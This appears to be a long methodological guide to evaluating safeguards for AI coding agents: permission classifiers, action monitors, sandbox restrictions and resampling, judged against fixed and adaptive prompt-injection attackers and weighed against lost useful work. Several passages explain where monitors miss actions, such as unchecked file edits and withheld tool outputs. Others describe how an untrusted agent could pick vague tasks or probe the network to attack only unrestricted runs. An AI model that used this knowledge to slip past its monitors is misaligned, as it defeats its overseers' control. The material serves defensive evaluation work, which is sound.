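In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting out-of-date files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they might cover and how sensitive the system was. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling only that user's job for that ticket, not the similarly named jobs beside it.

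The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to change something 253 times. A second model compared each action with the rule, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
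| File edits, not checked | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check, on the reasoning that a programmer can review and undo them later. In this test, the folder also held the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited those files instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to evade the classifier.

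Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 (35.9%) were edits that nobody checked and 64 (45.1%) got past the classifier, which together give the 81% end-to-end miss rate. If the classifier had also checked the edits and done equally well on them, that rate would have fallen only to about 70%. In this test, the classifier's errors accounted for more of the misses than the gap in coverage did. The size of that gap was also partly due to the set-up, because the agent sometimes failed to find the imitation commands supplied and the records were kept where it could edit them.

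The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two figures cover different sets of actions, and Ji and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Anthropic measured only actions that reached the classifier, from real sessions where someone had noticed a problem. Ji and colleagues counted every change and deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. Telling those items apart usually requires information about what exists on the system, such as who owns which job. The classifier lacks this information because Anthropic withholds tool outputs from it, so many of these actions were hidden from this monitor in the sense used earlier to sort attacks.

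Like the 17%, the 81% was measured on an agent that was trying to help, so it doesn't apply to an untrusted one. Ji and colleagues also warn that the false positive rate counts some mistakes more than once. When the classifier blocked a command that restarted several services, the agent often tried to restart them one at a time, and each block counted as another false positive. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the rate for first attempts separately.

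The same study also had the agent carry out tasks from start to finish. It safely completed 29.7% of them without any permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The difference is four tasks out of 128, each run once, so it could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, and the agent did slightly worse on those that involved deleting stored files.

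### How well people review commands

The usual alternative to a classifier is to ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well that works, with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

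Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the classifier and the testers, they would together stop 943, or 89.6%. The testers alone would catch 13.6% of the commands, but adding them to the classifier would raise the share caught by only 0.6 percentage points. They caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of the rest, so the two tend to miss the same commands. A real combination might do better, because a person who saw only a few doubtful commands could give each one more attention.

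Testers clearly missed dangerous commands partly because of inattention. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do review some requests closely. An evaluation that uses human reviewers should record how many prompts each reviewer had seen before the harmful one.

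Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to justify a new default, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The testers worked in a prepared environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study gives no false positive rate for either side, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. It supports the claim that routine approval by a busy user is a weak monitor, but it provides little evidence about a trained reviewer whose only job is to read alerts.

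Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But if the systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates, the comparison across all sessions could be quite different. Users also chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

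### Judging a command by its effects

Wu and colleagues built a monitor called Caper to catch harm that the text of a command doesn't reveal. Caper first runs each command in a sandbox and records the files the command changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the system keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

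Their second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a file. Each task has a *safe twin* with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is always a false alarm.

| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
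| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The twins show that the model was blocking commands on suspicion, and that only the observed effects let it tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Without the twins, predicting the effects would look like the best method. The gain in safety is less certain than the gain in accuracy on harmless commands. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker approving model, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

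Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The built-in classifier was running on a substitute model, so the higher figures may not describe Anthropic's product. They didn't run Claude Code with all approval switched off, so the results also don't show what auto mode contributed.

The false-block rate can also mislead, because it counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. TS-Guard, another monitor in the comparison, has a false-block rate of 8.8%, yet it blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the 204 tasks. Even if those tasks included every dangerous one, TS-Guard must have blocked a command in at least 75 of the 102 safe twins.

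Caper also relies on a permission restriction. Wu and colleagues disabled outbound network access in the sandbox because restoring the earlier state can't recall a message that has already left the machine. Their results hold only for that setting. Caper covers only shell commands, so other safeguards have to handle direct file edits.

### Subtracting the baseline

One of Anthropic's comparisons shows how much depends on the baseline. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, on Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic, the attack success rates were:

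| Agent | Most permissive mode | With automatic review | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of recent models | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 |

Claude Code with auto mode had the lower attack success rate, but its monitor had almost nothing to stop. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successful attacks. The models' resistance accounts for nearly all of the result, so the test provides very little evidence of how the monitor would perform with an agent that went along with the attack. Auto mode also includes a scanner that warns the agent about suspicious text, which may have contributed to the small difference.

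The 13.2 points for Codex cannot be attributed to its reviewer alone, because the permissive mode also lifts the sandbox. OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

Attack runs with an untrusted agent avoid this problem, provided that enough attacks succeed without the monitor to leave something to measure.

### Resampling

Resampling needs its own configuration because its effect is easy to credit to the monitor. If a monitor flags a step, the agent produces another version, and that version runs harmlessly, both the monitor's choice of step and the resampling played a part. The full factorial design separates the two effects. In the configuration with resampling alone, evaluators can resample randomly chosen steps as often as the monitor would have flagged steps.

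Retrying after a block differs from resampling in what the agent is told. In auto mode and in Caper, the agent learns that its action was refused and why, so it may change its plan. In resampling, it gets the same request again without that information. If the monitor-only configuration allows retries and the resampling configuration doesn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of resampling from the effect of retries, so the blue team should use the same retry rule in every configuration.

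The extra model calls belong in the results. Each new version costs one call to the agent and, if the monitor checks it, another call to the monitor. Wu and colleagues report average costs per SABER task of $0.0053 for the agent and $0.0135 for Caper's approving model, which flagged 23.7% of commands. Assuming that an extra version costs as much as an average step, resampling would change the total as follows:

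| Configuration | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Agent and monitor | $0.019 |
| The same, with a second version of each flagged step | about $0.023 |
| The same, with a second version of every step | about $0.038 |

Resampling every step would double the bill, and the same money could instead pay for a second check of each action or a stronger monitor. A fair test therefore includes a monitor-only configuration with the same budget as resampling. If attacks succeed as rarely in that configuration as they do with resampling, the benefit came from the extra computation, which the operator could use for either method. Evaluators should also record how often the resampled version still contains the harmful step, because resampling can help only when that step is gone.

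## Decide whether the attacker may adapt to each configuration

In the worked example, the red team wrote 200 attacks and ran all of them in every configuration. A real adversary that found the network closed would probably stop trying to send out the password and look for something the safeguards allow. Evaluators can measure how much a safeguard helps against a fixed set of attacks, or how much it helps when the red team may choose its best attack for each configuration. A safeguard can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

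### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A *fixed attacker* uses the same attacks whichever safeguards are on. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed attacker to measure its defence. It trains a model to disregard planted instructions, then tests it with attacks chosen independently of that model. An *adaptive attacker* changes its attacks to suit the configuration.

Let *s*(*a*, *c*) be the share of runs in which attack *a* succeeds under configuration *c*. Then:

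fixed attack success under *c* = average of *s*(*a*, *c*) over the attacks in the test set

adaptive attack success under *c* = maximum of *s*(*a*, *c*) over all allowed attacks

If the allowed attacks include the test set, the second rate can't be lower than the first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only the strongest possible attacker matters when judging how robust a defence is. No red team can try every attack, so its best result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

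Evaluators have to write down which attacks they allow. The definition should be the same for every configuration and should cover the harms that count, what the red team knows about the safeguards, how many attempts it gets, and how much time and computing power it may use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two attack success rates may not be comparable if the attackers had different resources or information, or if one rate counts single attempts and the other counts the best of many. If a red team spent three weeks on the full system and an afternoon on the monitor alone, the monitor alone could look safer.

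### The worked example with an adaptive attacker

Suppose the red team can now pick whichever of the four classes works best in each configuration. The middle column below shows its success rate. The last column also accounts for the size of the harm, with a weight of 10 for removable attacks and 1 for task-bound attacks. These weights are invented, like the counts. *Expected harm* is the success rate multiplied by the weight, and the attacker picks the class where it is highest.

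| Configuration | Highest attack success | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Restriction only | 80% | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Monitoring only | 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Both | 50% | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The restriction doesn't lower attack success, whether evaluators add it first or last. It stops every removable attack, but the attacker switches to a task-bound one that succeeds just as often. Monitoring lowers attack success by 30 points with or without the restriction.

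The restriction reduces expected harm the most. The attacker still succeeds 80% of the time, but can do only a tenth of the damage. In the server repair, the attacker might break the website's configuration, which the operator can restore from a copy, instead of stealing the database password. A restriction often makes harm less severe without making it less frequent, so evaluators need to score both severity and frequency.

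The next table gives each safeguard's Shapley share under four measures. The averages use the original 200 attacks.

| Measure | Restriction's share | Monitoring's share |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success (fixed attacker) | 27.5 points | 37.5 points |
| Highest attack success (adaptive attacker) | 0 points | 30 points |
| Average expected harm (fixed attacker) | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Highest expected harm (adaptive attacker) | 5.85 | 1.65 |

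In this example, weighting by harm changes which safeguard contributes more, while letting the attacker adapt widens the gap between them. Against an adaptive attacker, the restriction has the larger share of the reduction in expected harm whenever a removable attack is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a task-bound one, so the weight doesn't have to be as large as 10. If task-bound attacks are more harmful, as when the server runs a hospital's emergency line, the restriction's share falls to zero again.

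### Choosing the weights

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the "blast radius". It thinks better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also argues for looking beyond the average. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, five harmful tasks had an average success rate of 57%. They ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that a harm with a low success rate may still deserve attention if its consequences are serious.

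Severity scales can help evaluators choose weights, but the scores are not themselves weights. For its study of real Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model score harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Using these scores as weights would make the leak only 1.4 times as bad as the deletion, and few companies would agree. Evaluators should ask the operator how many incidents of one kind would be as bad as one incident of another kind, and settle the weights before seeing any results. They should then check whether other plausible weights would change the ranking.

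### How much adaptation changes the results

In January 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute showed how large the gap can be by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt-injection attacks better than its predecessor. Their red team developed new attacks on some of the AgentDojo tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The model is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but anyone who had tested it only with the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk. Nasr and colleagues later attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

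Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an automated attacker so that others could repeat this kind of test. It gets six rounds to improve an attack, doesn't know which defence is running, and learns only how often each version succeeds. These are some of the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier removes suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
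| ProtectAI | Classifier removes suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model cleans the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan, with a model judging instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Five of the ten defences in the study kept the fixed attack near zero on this agent. Adaptation raised attack success against all of these except Progent, the privilege-control system mentioned earlier, where the adaptive rate was 7.7%. Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so Progent lowered that rate by about 45 points and PIGuard by about 24. Someone who saw only the fixed results would have had no reason to prefer Progent.

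The comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that permission rules hold up better than classifiers when attackers adapt. PIGuard and the other filters check what the agent reads, not what it does, so they are only a rough stand-in for a monitor of its actions. Ma and colleagues also required each adaptive attack to differ from the ones it started from, which left some adaptive rates below the fixed ones, even though an attacker free to reuse old attacks would never do worse by adapting. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) instead reports the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack for each defence. PIGuard and two other defences had low fixed rates there but adaptive rates as high as 50.0%.

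A smaller test of Progent shows why a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, ran it three times with a small open model on three AgentDojo applications:

| Application | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
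| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules. It did worse than the fixed attack on average, probably because the changes also made it less persuasive to the agent. But an attacker could use whichever attack works better in each application, which gives a mean success rate of 4.8%. That is the better estimate for an adaptive attacker, and a stronger attack might raise it.

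Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They acknowledge that they did not test attacks that use only the actions Progent permits. A capable attacker would probably turn to these task-bound attacks once a restriction had blocked the others.

An untrusted agent may also have choices that an outside attacker lacks. In AutoDojo, PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user fully specified the task, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to whatever the agent read. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't control which task the agent is doing, but the agent knows its task and could wait for a vague one. A red team playing an untrusted agent should therefore be free to choose the task as well as the attack.

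### Adaptation and repetition

An attacker with several attempts can succeed more often without learning anything from the failures. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 held attack success on a prompt-injection benchmark to roughly 0.1% for single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone, without adaptation, could explain the whole increase. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time. A single-attempt rate of 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, would give just under 6%.

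Evaluators can separate the two effects by adding an attacker that gets the same number of attempts but doesn't change its approach between them. Any difference in success between this attacker and the adaptive one comes from adaptation.

Repeated attempts help an attacker much more with some harms than with others. When CAISI tried each of its five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, all five tasks would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so at least one must have been much harder than the average suggests.

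Public competitions raise the same issue. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and every model failed at least once. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. A rate of 0.5% means one success in 200 attempts on average, so an attacker who can make thousands of attempts is still likely to succeed. Evaluators should therefore report each rate with the number of attempts allowed.

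### Two tests of Claude Code's monitor

Apollo Research, a UK organisation that tests AI systems, spent two weeks attacking the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists three kinds of test: harmful actions inserted into records of real coding sessions, a fixed monitoring benchmark, and a dynamic exercise. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

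The two rates combine the shared attacks with a held-out set that Anthropic never saw. A drop on the shared attacks alone could mean that Anthropic had fixed only those cases. On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one missed about 7.8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The new version could still be worse on some classes of attack. If the same proportions applied to a class where the old version missed fewer than about 4% of attacks, the new version would miss more of them than the old one did.

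This is good evidence of improvement against a fixed attacker. Because the comparison used the same held-out attacks before and after the change, it doesn't show what a red team would find after studying the new version. Apollo expects to run further campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors, which would help answer that question.

The Trajectory Labs comparison of Claude Code and Codex also used fixed attacks. Anthropic says they were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models whose results it reports. Chouldechova and colleagues call attacks like these, which are built on one system and used on another, "transfer" attacks, as opposed to "direct" attacks on the system under test. No reported model was unfairly disadvantaged by being the one the attackers practised on, but the test measured only resistance to one set of attacks built for a different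 model.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat a robust model were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, attacks optimised on Opus 4.7 would tend to fail against them, even if a red team could find others that worked. The 0% for auto mode therefore covers only these 720 attempts per model, and an adaptive test could produce a higher rate. The same applies to the 5.83% for Codex.

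### Careless agents

Critics might object that worst-case tests exaggerate the danger from a merely careless agent. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread a name isn't looking for harm its monitor will miss. Anthropic warns that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Dziemian and colleagues likewise describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen, because their participants knew more about the agent than real attackers usually would.

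The objection is right about careless agents, and ignoring it could lead to bad decisions. In the worked example, if the agent's errors were spread evenly across the four classes, as the attacks are, removing the restriction from a system without a monitor would double the number of incidents. Yet the restriction looks useless when judged by the highest attack success rate.

Fixed attacks have the opposite problem, because they overstate the strength of a defence that its designers have tuned to them. PIGuard's rise from 0.0% to 28.0% shows that a perfect score on familiar attacks may mean little. A published set of attacks is also a poor sample of careless behaviour, since researchers wrote it to represent deliberate attacks. Evaluators who mainly worry about carelessness should collect harmful actions from real sessions and withhold some of them from the people who design the safeguards.

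For an untrusted agent, the adaptive result should carry more weight, though that result depends on the red team's skill. The red team might find attacks that the agent would not think of, or miss some that a more capable agent would find.

### Running both tests

Evaluators can first run the fixed set of attacks in every configuration, which gives the contributions and interactions described earlier. The red team then looks for better attacks against each configuration, with the same time, information and number of attempts for each. The evaluators add these attacks to the fixed set, run the combined set in every configuration, and take the highest success rate and the highest expected harm in each.

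Pooling the attacks can reveal where the red team didn't search hard enough. Suppose an attack written for the full system works better against the monitor alone than the attack written for the monitor alone. The red team evidently stopped searching too early for the monitor-only configuration, and without pooling, the monitor would have looked more effective than it was.

Choosing the highest of many measured rates also introduces an error in the other direction, because an attack can rank first by luck. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and evaluators run each one ten times, there is a 77% chance that at least one will succeed in 30% or more of its runs. Evaluators should therefore use one set of runs to choose the best attack and a fresh set to measure it, preferably on tasks the red team has not seen.

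## Score what each safeguard costs in useful work

Switching the agent off would bring attack success to zero but would also end its useful work. Some safeguards come close to switching it off, as PACE's path confinement did when used alone on AgentDyn. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much useful work is lost under each configuration as carefully as they measure the attacks prevented, and compare safeguards at similar levels of lost work.

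### What to count

Usefulness is the main measure of a safeguard's burden, but a safeguard can be burdensome without lowering it. For example, an agent that stops twenty times to ask for approval may still finish every task, but someone has to answer each request.

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Honest tasks that fail | Completed tasks as a share of honest runs, with the same scoring in every configuration |
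| Harmless actions refused | Refusals in honest runs, and the number of runs with at least one |
| Interruptions | Times per run that the agent stops and waits for a person |
| Human review time | Minutes people spend on prompts and alerts, including time to understand the context |
| Delay | Time from start to finish, for typical runs and for the slowest tenth |
| Model calls | Money spent on the agent and the monitor, per completed task |
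| Upkeep of permission rules | Hours spent writing and changing rules, and the number of exceptions users request |

Interruptions and review time should be counted separately. Answering a prompt may take five seconds, but the agent can wait an hour for the answer if the user is in a meeting. Tests are most likely to miss the work of maintaining permission rules, because evaluators write the rules once, while an operator has to change them whenever the agent's work changes.

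An agent can sometimes complete a task even after a safeguard refuses one of its actions. In the server repair, a sandbox might stop the agent from installing a package for the whole machine, but the agent could install it in its own folder with a few extra commands. If a monitor refuses the only command that restarts the service, however, the task fails. Both cases appear in the log as one refusal, so evaluators can't infer usefulness from a false positive rate. For example, Jing's sandbox denied 11.1% of harmless tasks in simulation, but an agent might have completed some of them another way.

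An untrusted agent can also use its ability to find another route to get past a safeguard. If honest runs allow retries after a refusal, attack runs should allow them too. Otherwise the usefulness figure would come from a more forgiving system than the attack figure.

A safeguard's effect on usefulness should be measured on runs without attacks. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a defence that checks each tool call against permissions derived from the user's request. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the defence lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 64.3% when there were no attacks. When attacks were present, it raised that share from 55.2% to 62.1%, presumably because fewer attacks diverted the agent from its work. The second comparison mixes a safety benefit with the loss of usefulness, so an evaluator who used it would conclude that the defence does not reduce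 usefulness at all.

### Honest tasks in the worked example

Suppose the evaluators of the server-repair agent also write 200 honest tasks and run each once in every configuration. The table shows the invented results next to the earlier attack results.

| Configuration | Honest tasks completed, of 200 | Usefulness | Successful attacks, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 180 | 90% | 160 |
| Restriction only | 168 | 84% | 80 |
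| Monitoring only | 176 | 88% | 60 |
| Both | 164 | 82% | 30 |

Restriction reduces the number of tasks completed by 12 and monitoring reduces it by 4, whether evaluators add each one first or last. These losses therefore add up, while the protection overlaps by 25 points. Adding the restriction lowers usefulness by 6 points in either case, but it lowers attack success by 40 points in an unprotected system and by only 15 in a monitored one. In real systems the losses may also overlap, for instance if both safeguards refuse the same harmless command, so evaluators should calculate contributions and interactions for usefulness too.

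The honest runs also help show whether the monitor stops hidden attacks merely by blocking many unusual commands. The agent lost only 4 tasks, which seems to count against this, but it may have recovered from most of the mistaken blocks. Counting the monitor's refusals in honest runs would help settle the question.

### Comparing at equal cost

Monitoring beats restriction on both measures here. Often, though, one safeguard stops more attacks but also prevents more useful work, so a direct comparison can't show which is better. Evaluators can then adjust one safeguard until both prevent the same amount of useful work. Many monitors have a threshold that can be changed to make them block more or less often.

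Suppose the evaluators make the monitor stricter until the agent completes 168 honest tasks, the same number as with the restriction. Then 44 of the 200 attacks succeed, compared with 80 with the restriction. For the same loss of 12 tasks, the stricter monitor prevents 116 attacks and the restriction prevents 80.

The result could still change once evaluators account for severity. The earlier weights were 10 for a removable attack and 1 for a task-bound one. All 80 attacks that get past the restriction are task-bound, so they amount to 80 units of harm. The 44 attacks that get past the stricter monitor would exceed 80 units if more than four of them were removable.

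Even when the stricter monitor and the restriction leave the agent equally useful, the monitor may send more alerts to people and the restriction may take more upkeep. Evaluators should decide before the test which burden to hold equal, and report the others too. They should also try loosening the restriction, perhaps by approving one more network address, so that they don't compare a carefully tuned monitor with an untuned restriction.

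With both safeguards on, the agent completes 164 tasks and 30 attacks succeed. The evaluators could compare this with the monitor alone, made even stricter until the agent again completes 164 tasks. If fewer than 30 attacks then succeeded, the operator would do better to tighten the monitor than to add the restriction, at least for this mix of attacks.

### The safety-usefulness frontier

A configuration is on the *safety-usefulness frontier* if no other tested configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In the example, restriction alone is off the frontier because ordinary monitoring lets the agent complete more tasks and stops more attacks. All the other configurations, including the one with the stricter monitor, are on the frontier. The choice among them depends on how much the operator values safety relative to useful work.

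It is tempting to settle the choice with a single ratio, such as attacks prevented per honest task lost:

| Configuration | Honest tasks lost | Attacks prevented | Attacks prevented per task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | 12 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Monitoring only | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| Stricter monitoring only | 12 | 116 | 9.7 |
| Both | 16 | 130 | 8.1 |

Ordinary monitoring has by far the best ratio, but it lets 60 attacks through, twice as many as the two safeguards together. The ratio doesn't measure how much risk remains, so a safeguard that prevented two attacks and made no honest tasks fail would have an infinite ratio while leaving the system almost unprotected. The ratio is also unstable when a safeguard makes only a few honest tasks fail. If two more honest tasks had happened to succeed with monitoring on, monitoring's ratio would have doubled to 50.

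An operator can instead ask whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. As a rough rule, it is worth adding if:

(chance that a run is an attack) × (harm from one success, measured in honest tasks) × (fall in attack success) > (fall in usefulness)

Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. Adding monitoring to the unprotected system is worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than 40 completed tasks do good. Adding the restriction after that is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than 400 completed tasks do good. A company whose agent can reach customer data would probably use both, while one that runs its agent on disposable test machines might use only monitoring.

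Operators could also use a safeguard only some of the time. Monitoring every run and restricting two-thirds of them at random would average 168 completed tasks and 40 successful attacks, slightly better than the stricter monitor. This works only if the agent can't tell which runs are restricted, because an untrusted agent could test the network first and attack only in the unrestricted runs.

Published results can show a frontier too. In the ToolFence paper, Li and colleagues compared 11 defences, including their own, with no defence on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-max. These are six of the results:

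| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Spotlighting | 70.1% | 11.2% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% |
| AttriGuard | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% |

Only Spotlighting and ToolFence are on this frontier. AttriGuard, CaMeL and ToolFence all had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent's task completion rate was 21 percentage points higher with ToolFence than with CaMeL. In the runs that Li and colleagues timed, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. ToolFence's developers ran the comparison themselves and used fixed attack templates, so the three attack success rates might well differ against an adaptive attacker.

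### What restrictions cost in a shell

*Permission Denied* directly measures how much permission restrictions reduce an agent's useful work. The study ran 12 pairings of a model and an agent program on 89 shell tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, under three policies. The first gave the agent administrator rights and an open network. The second removed administrator rights. The strictest also made most of the file system read-only and limited the network to 205 approved domains and the address of the agent program's vendor.

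Under the strictest policy, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all pairings, and spending rose by 16% to 167%. The table shows four of the pairings. Its cost columns show the money spent on all 89 tasks divided by the number completed.

| Model | Completed, no restriction | Completed, strictest policy | Cost per completed task, no restriction | Cost per completed task, strictest policy |
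|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $0.61 | $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $0.63 | $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $1.74 | $2.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $0.21 | $0.32 |

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks of any model, but its spending rose the most. GPT-5.6 Luna's spending rose the least, but it lost almost as many tasks as the model that lost the most. An evaluator who measured only lost tasks or only spending would choose the wrong model for an operator who cares about the other.

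On average across the 12 pairings, removing administrator rights accounts for about 12 of the 14 points lost. The network and file limits might have accounted for more of the loss if the study had added them first. It always added them last, when many tasks that need to write to system folders had already failed without administrator rights. The order in which safeguards are added therefore affects the measured loss of useful work in the same way as it affects attack success.

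Refusals were a poor guide to failure. Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete logs contained at least one refusal. The outcomes depended partly on whether the benchmark's own solution to the task still worked:

| Tasks | Runs without a refusal that succeeded | Runs with a refusal that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's solution still works | 80.5% | 59.1% |
| A different solution is necessary | 66.2% | 46.7% |

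About half of the runs that had a request refused still completed the task. The gap between the columns probably overstates the damage from refusals, because harder tasks tend to cause both refusals and failures. The raw number of refusals is an even less reliable measure of the damage. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals each, some of them from installers that retry automatically.

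An agent that succeeds after a refusal may still cost more to run. On a compiler-building task, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate stayed near 84%, but the median cost of a run rose 2.9 times. When an approved route was closed, the agent usually built the missing tools itself. More runs also reached the time limit under the strictest policy. Some of those runs might succeed with a longer limit, at a higher cost, so usefulness figures should be reported with their time limits.

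### Choosing and scoring the honest tasks

The amount of useful work lost to a restriction depends heavily on which honest tasks evaluators choose. In *Permission Denied*, success under the strictest policy fell by only 2 points on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, but by 15.8 points on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. The average loss across these 82 tasks was 7.4 points, but it would be about 3.4 points for an operator with only a tenth of its tasks of the second kind. Evaluators can sort tasks before they run any agent by replaying known solutions under the restriction, which takes little compute.

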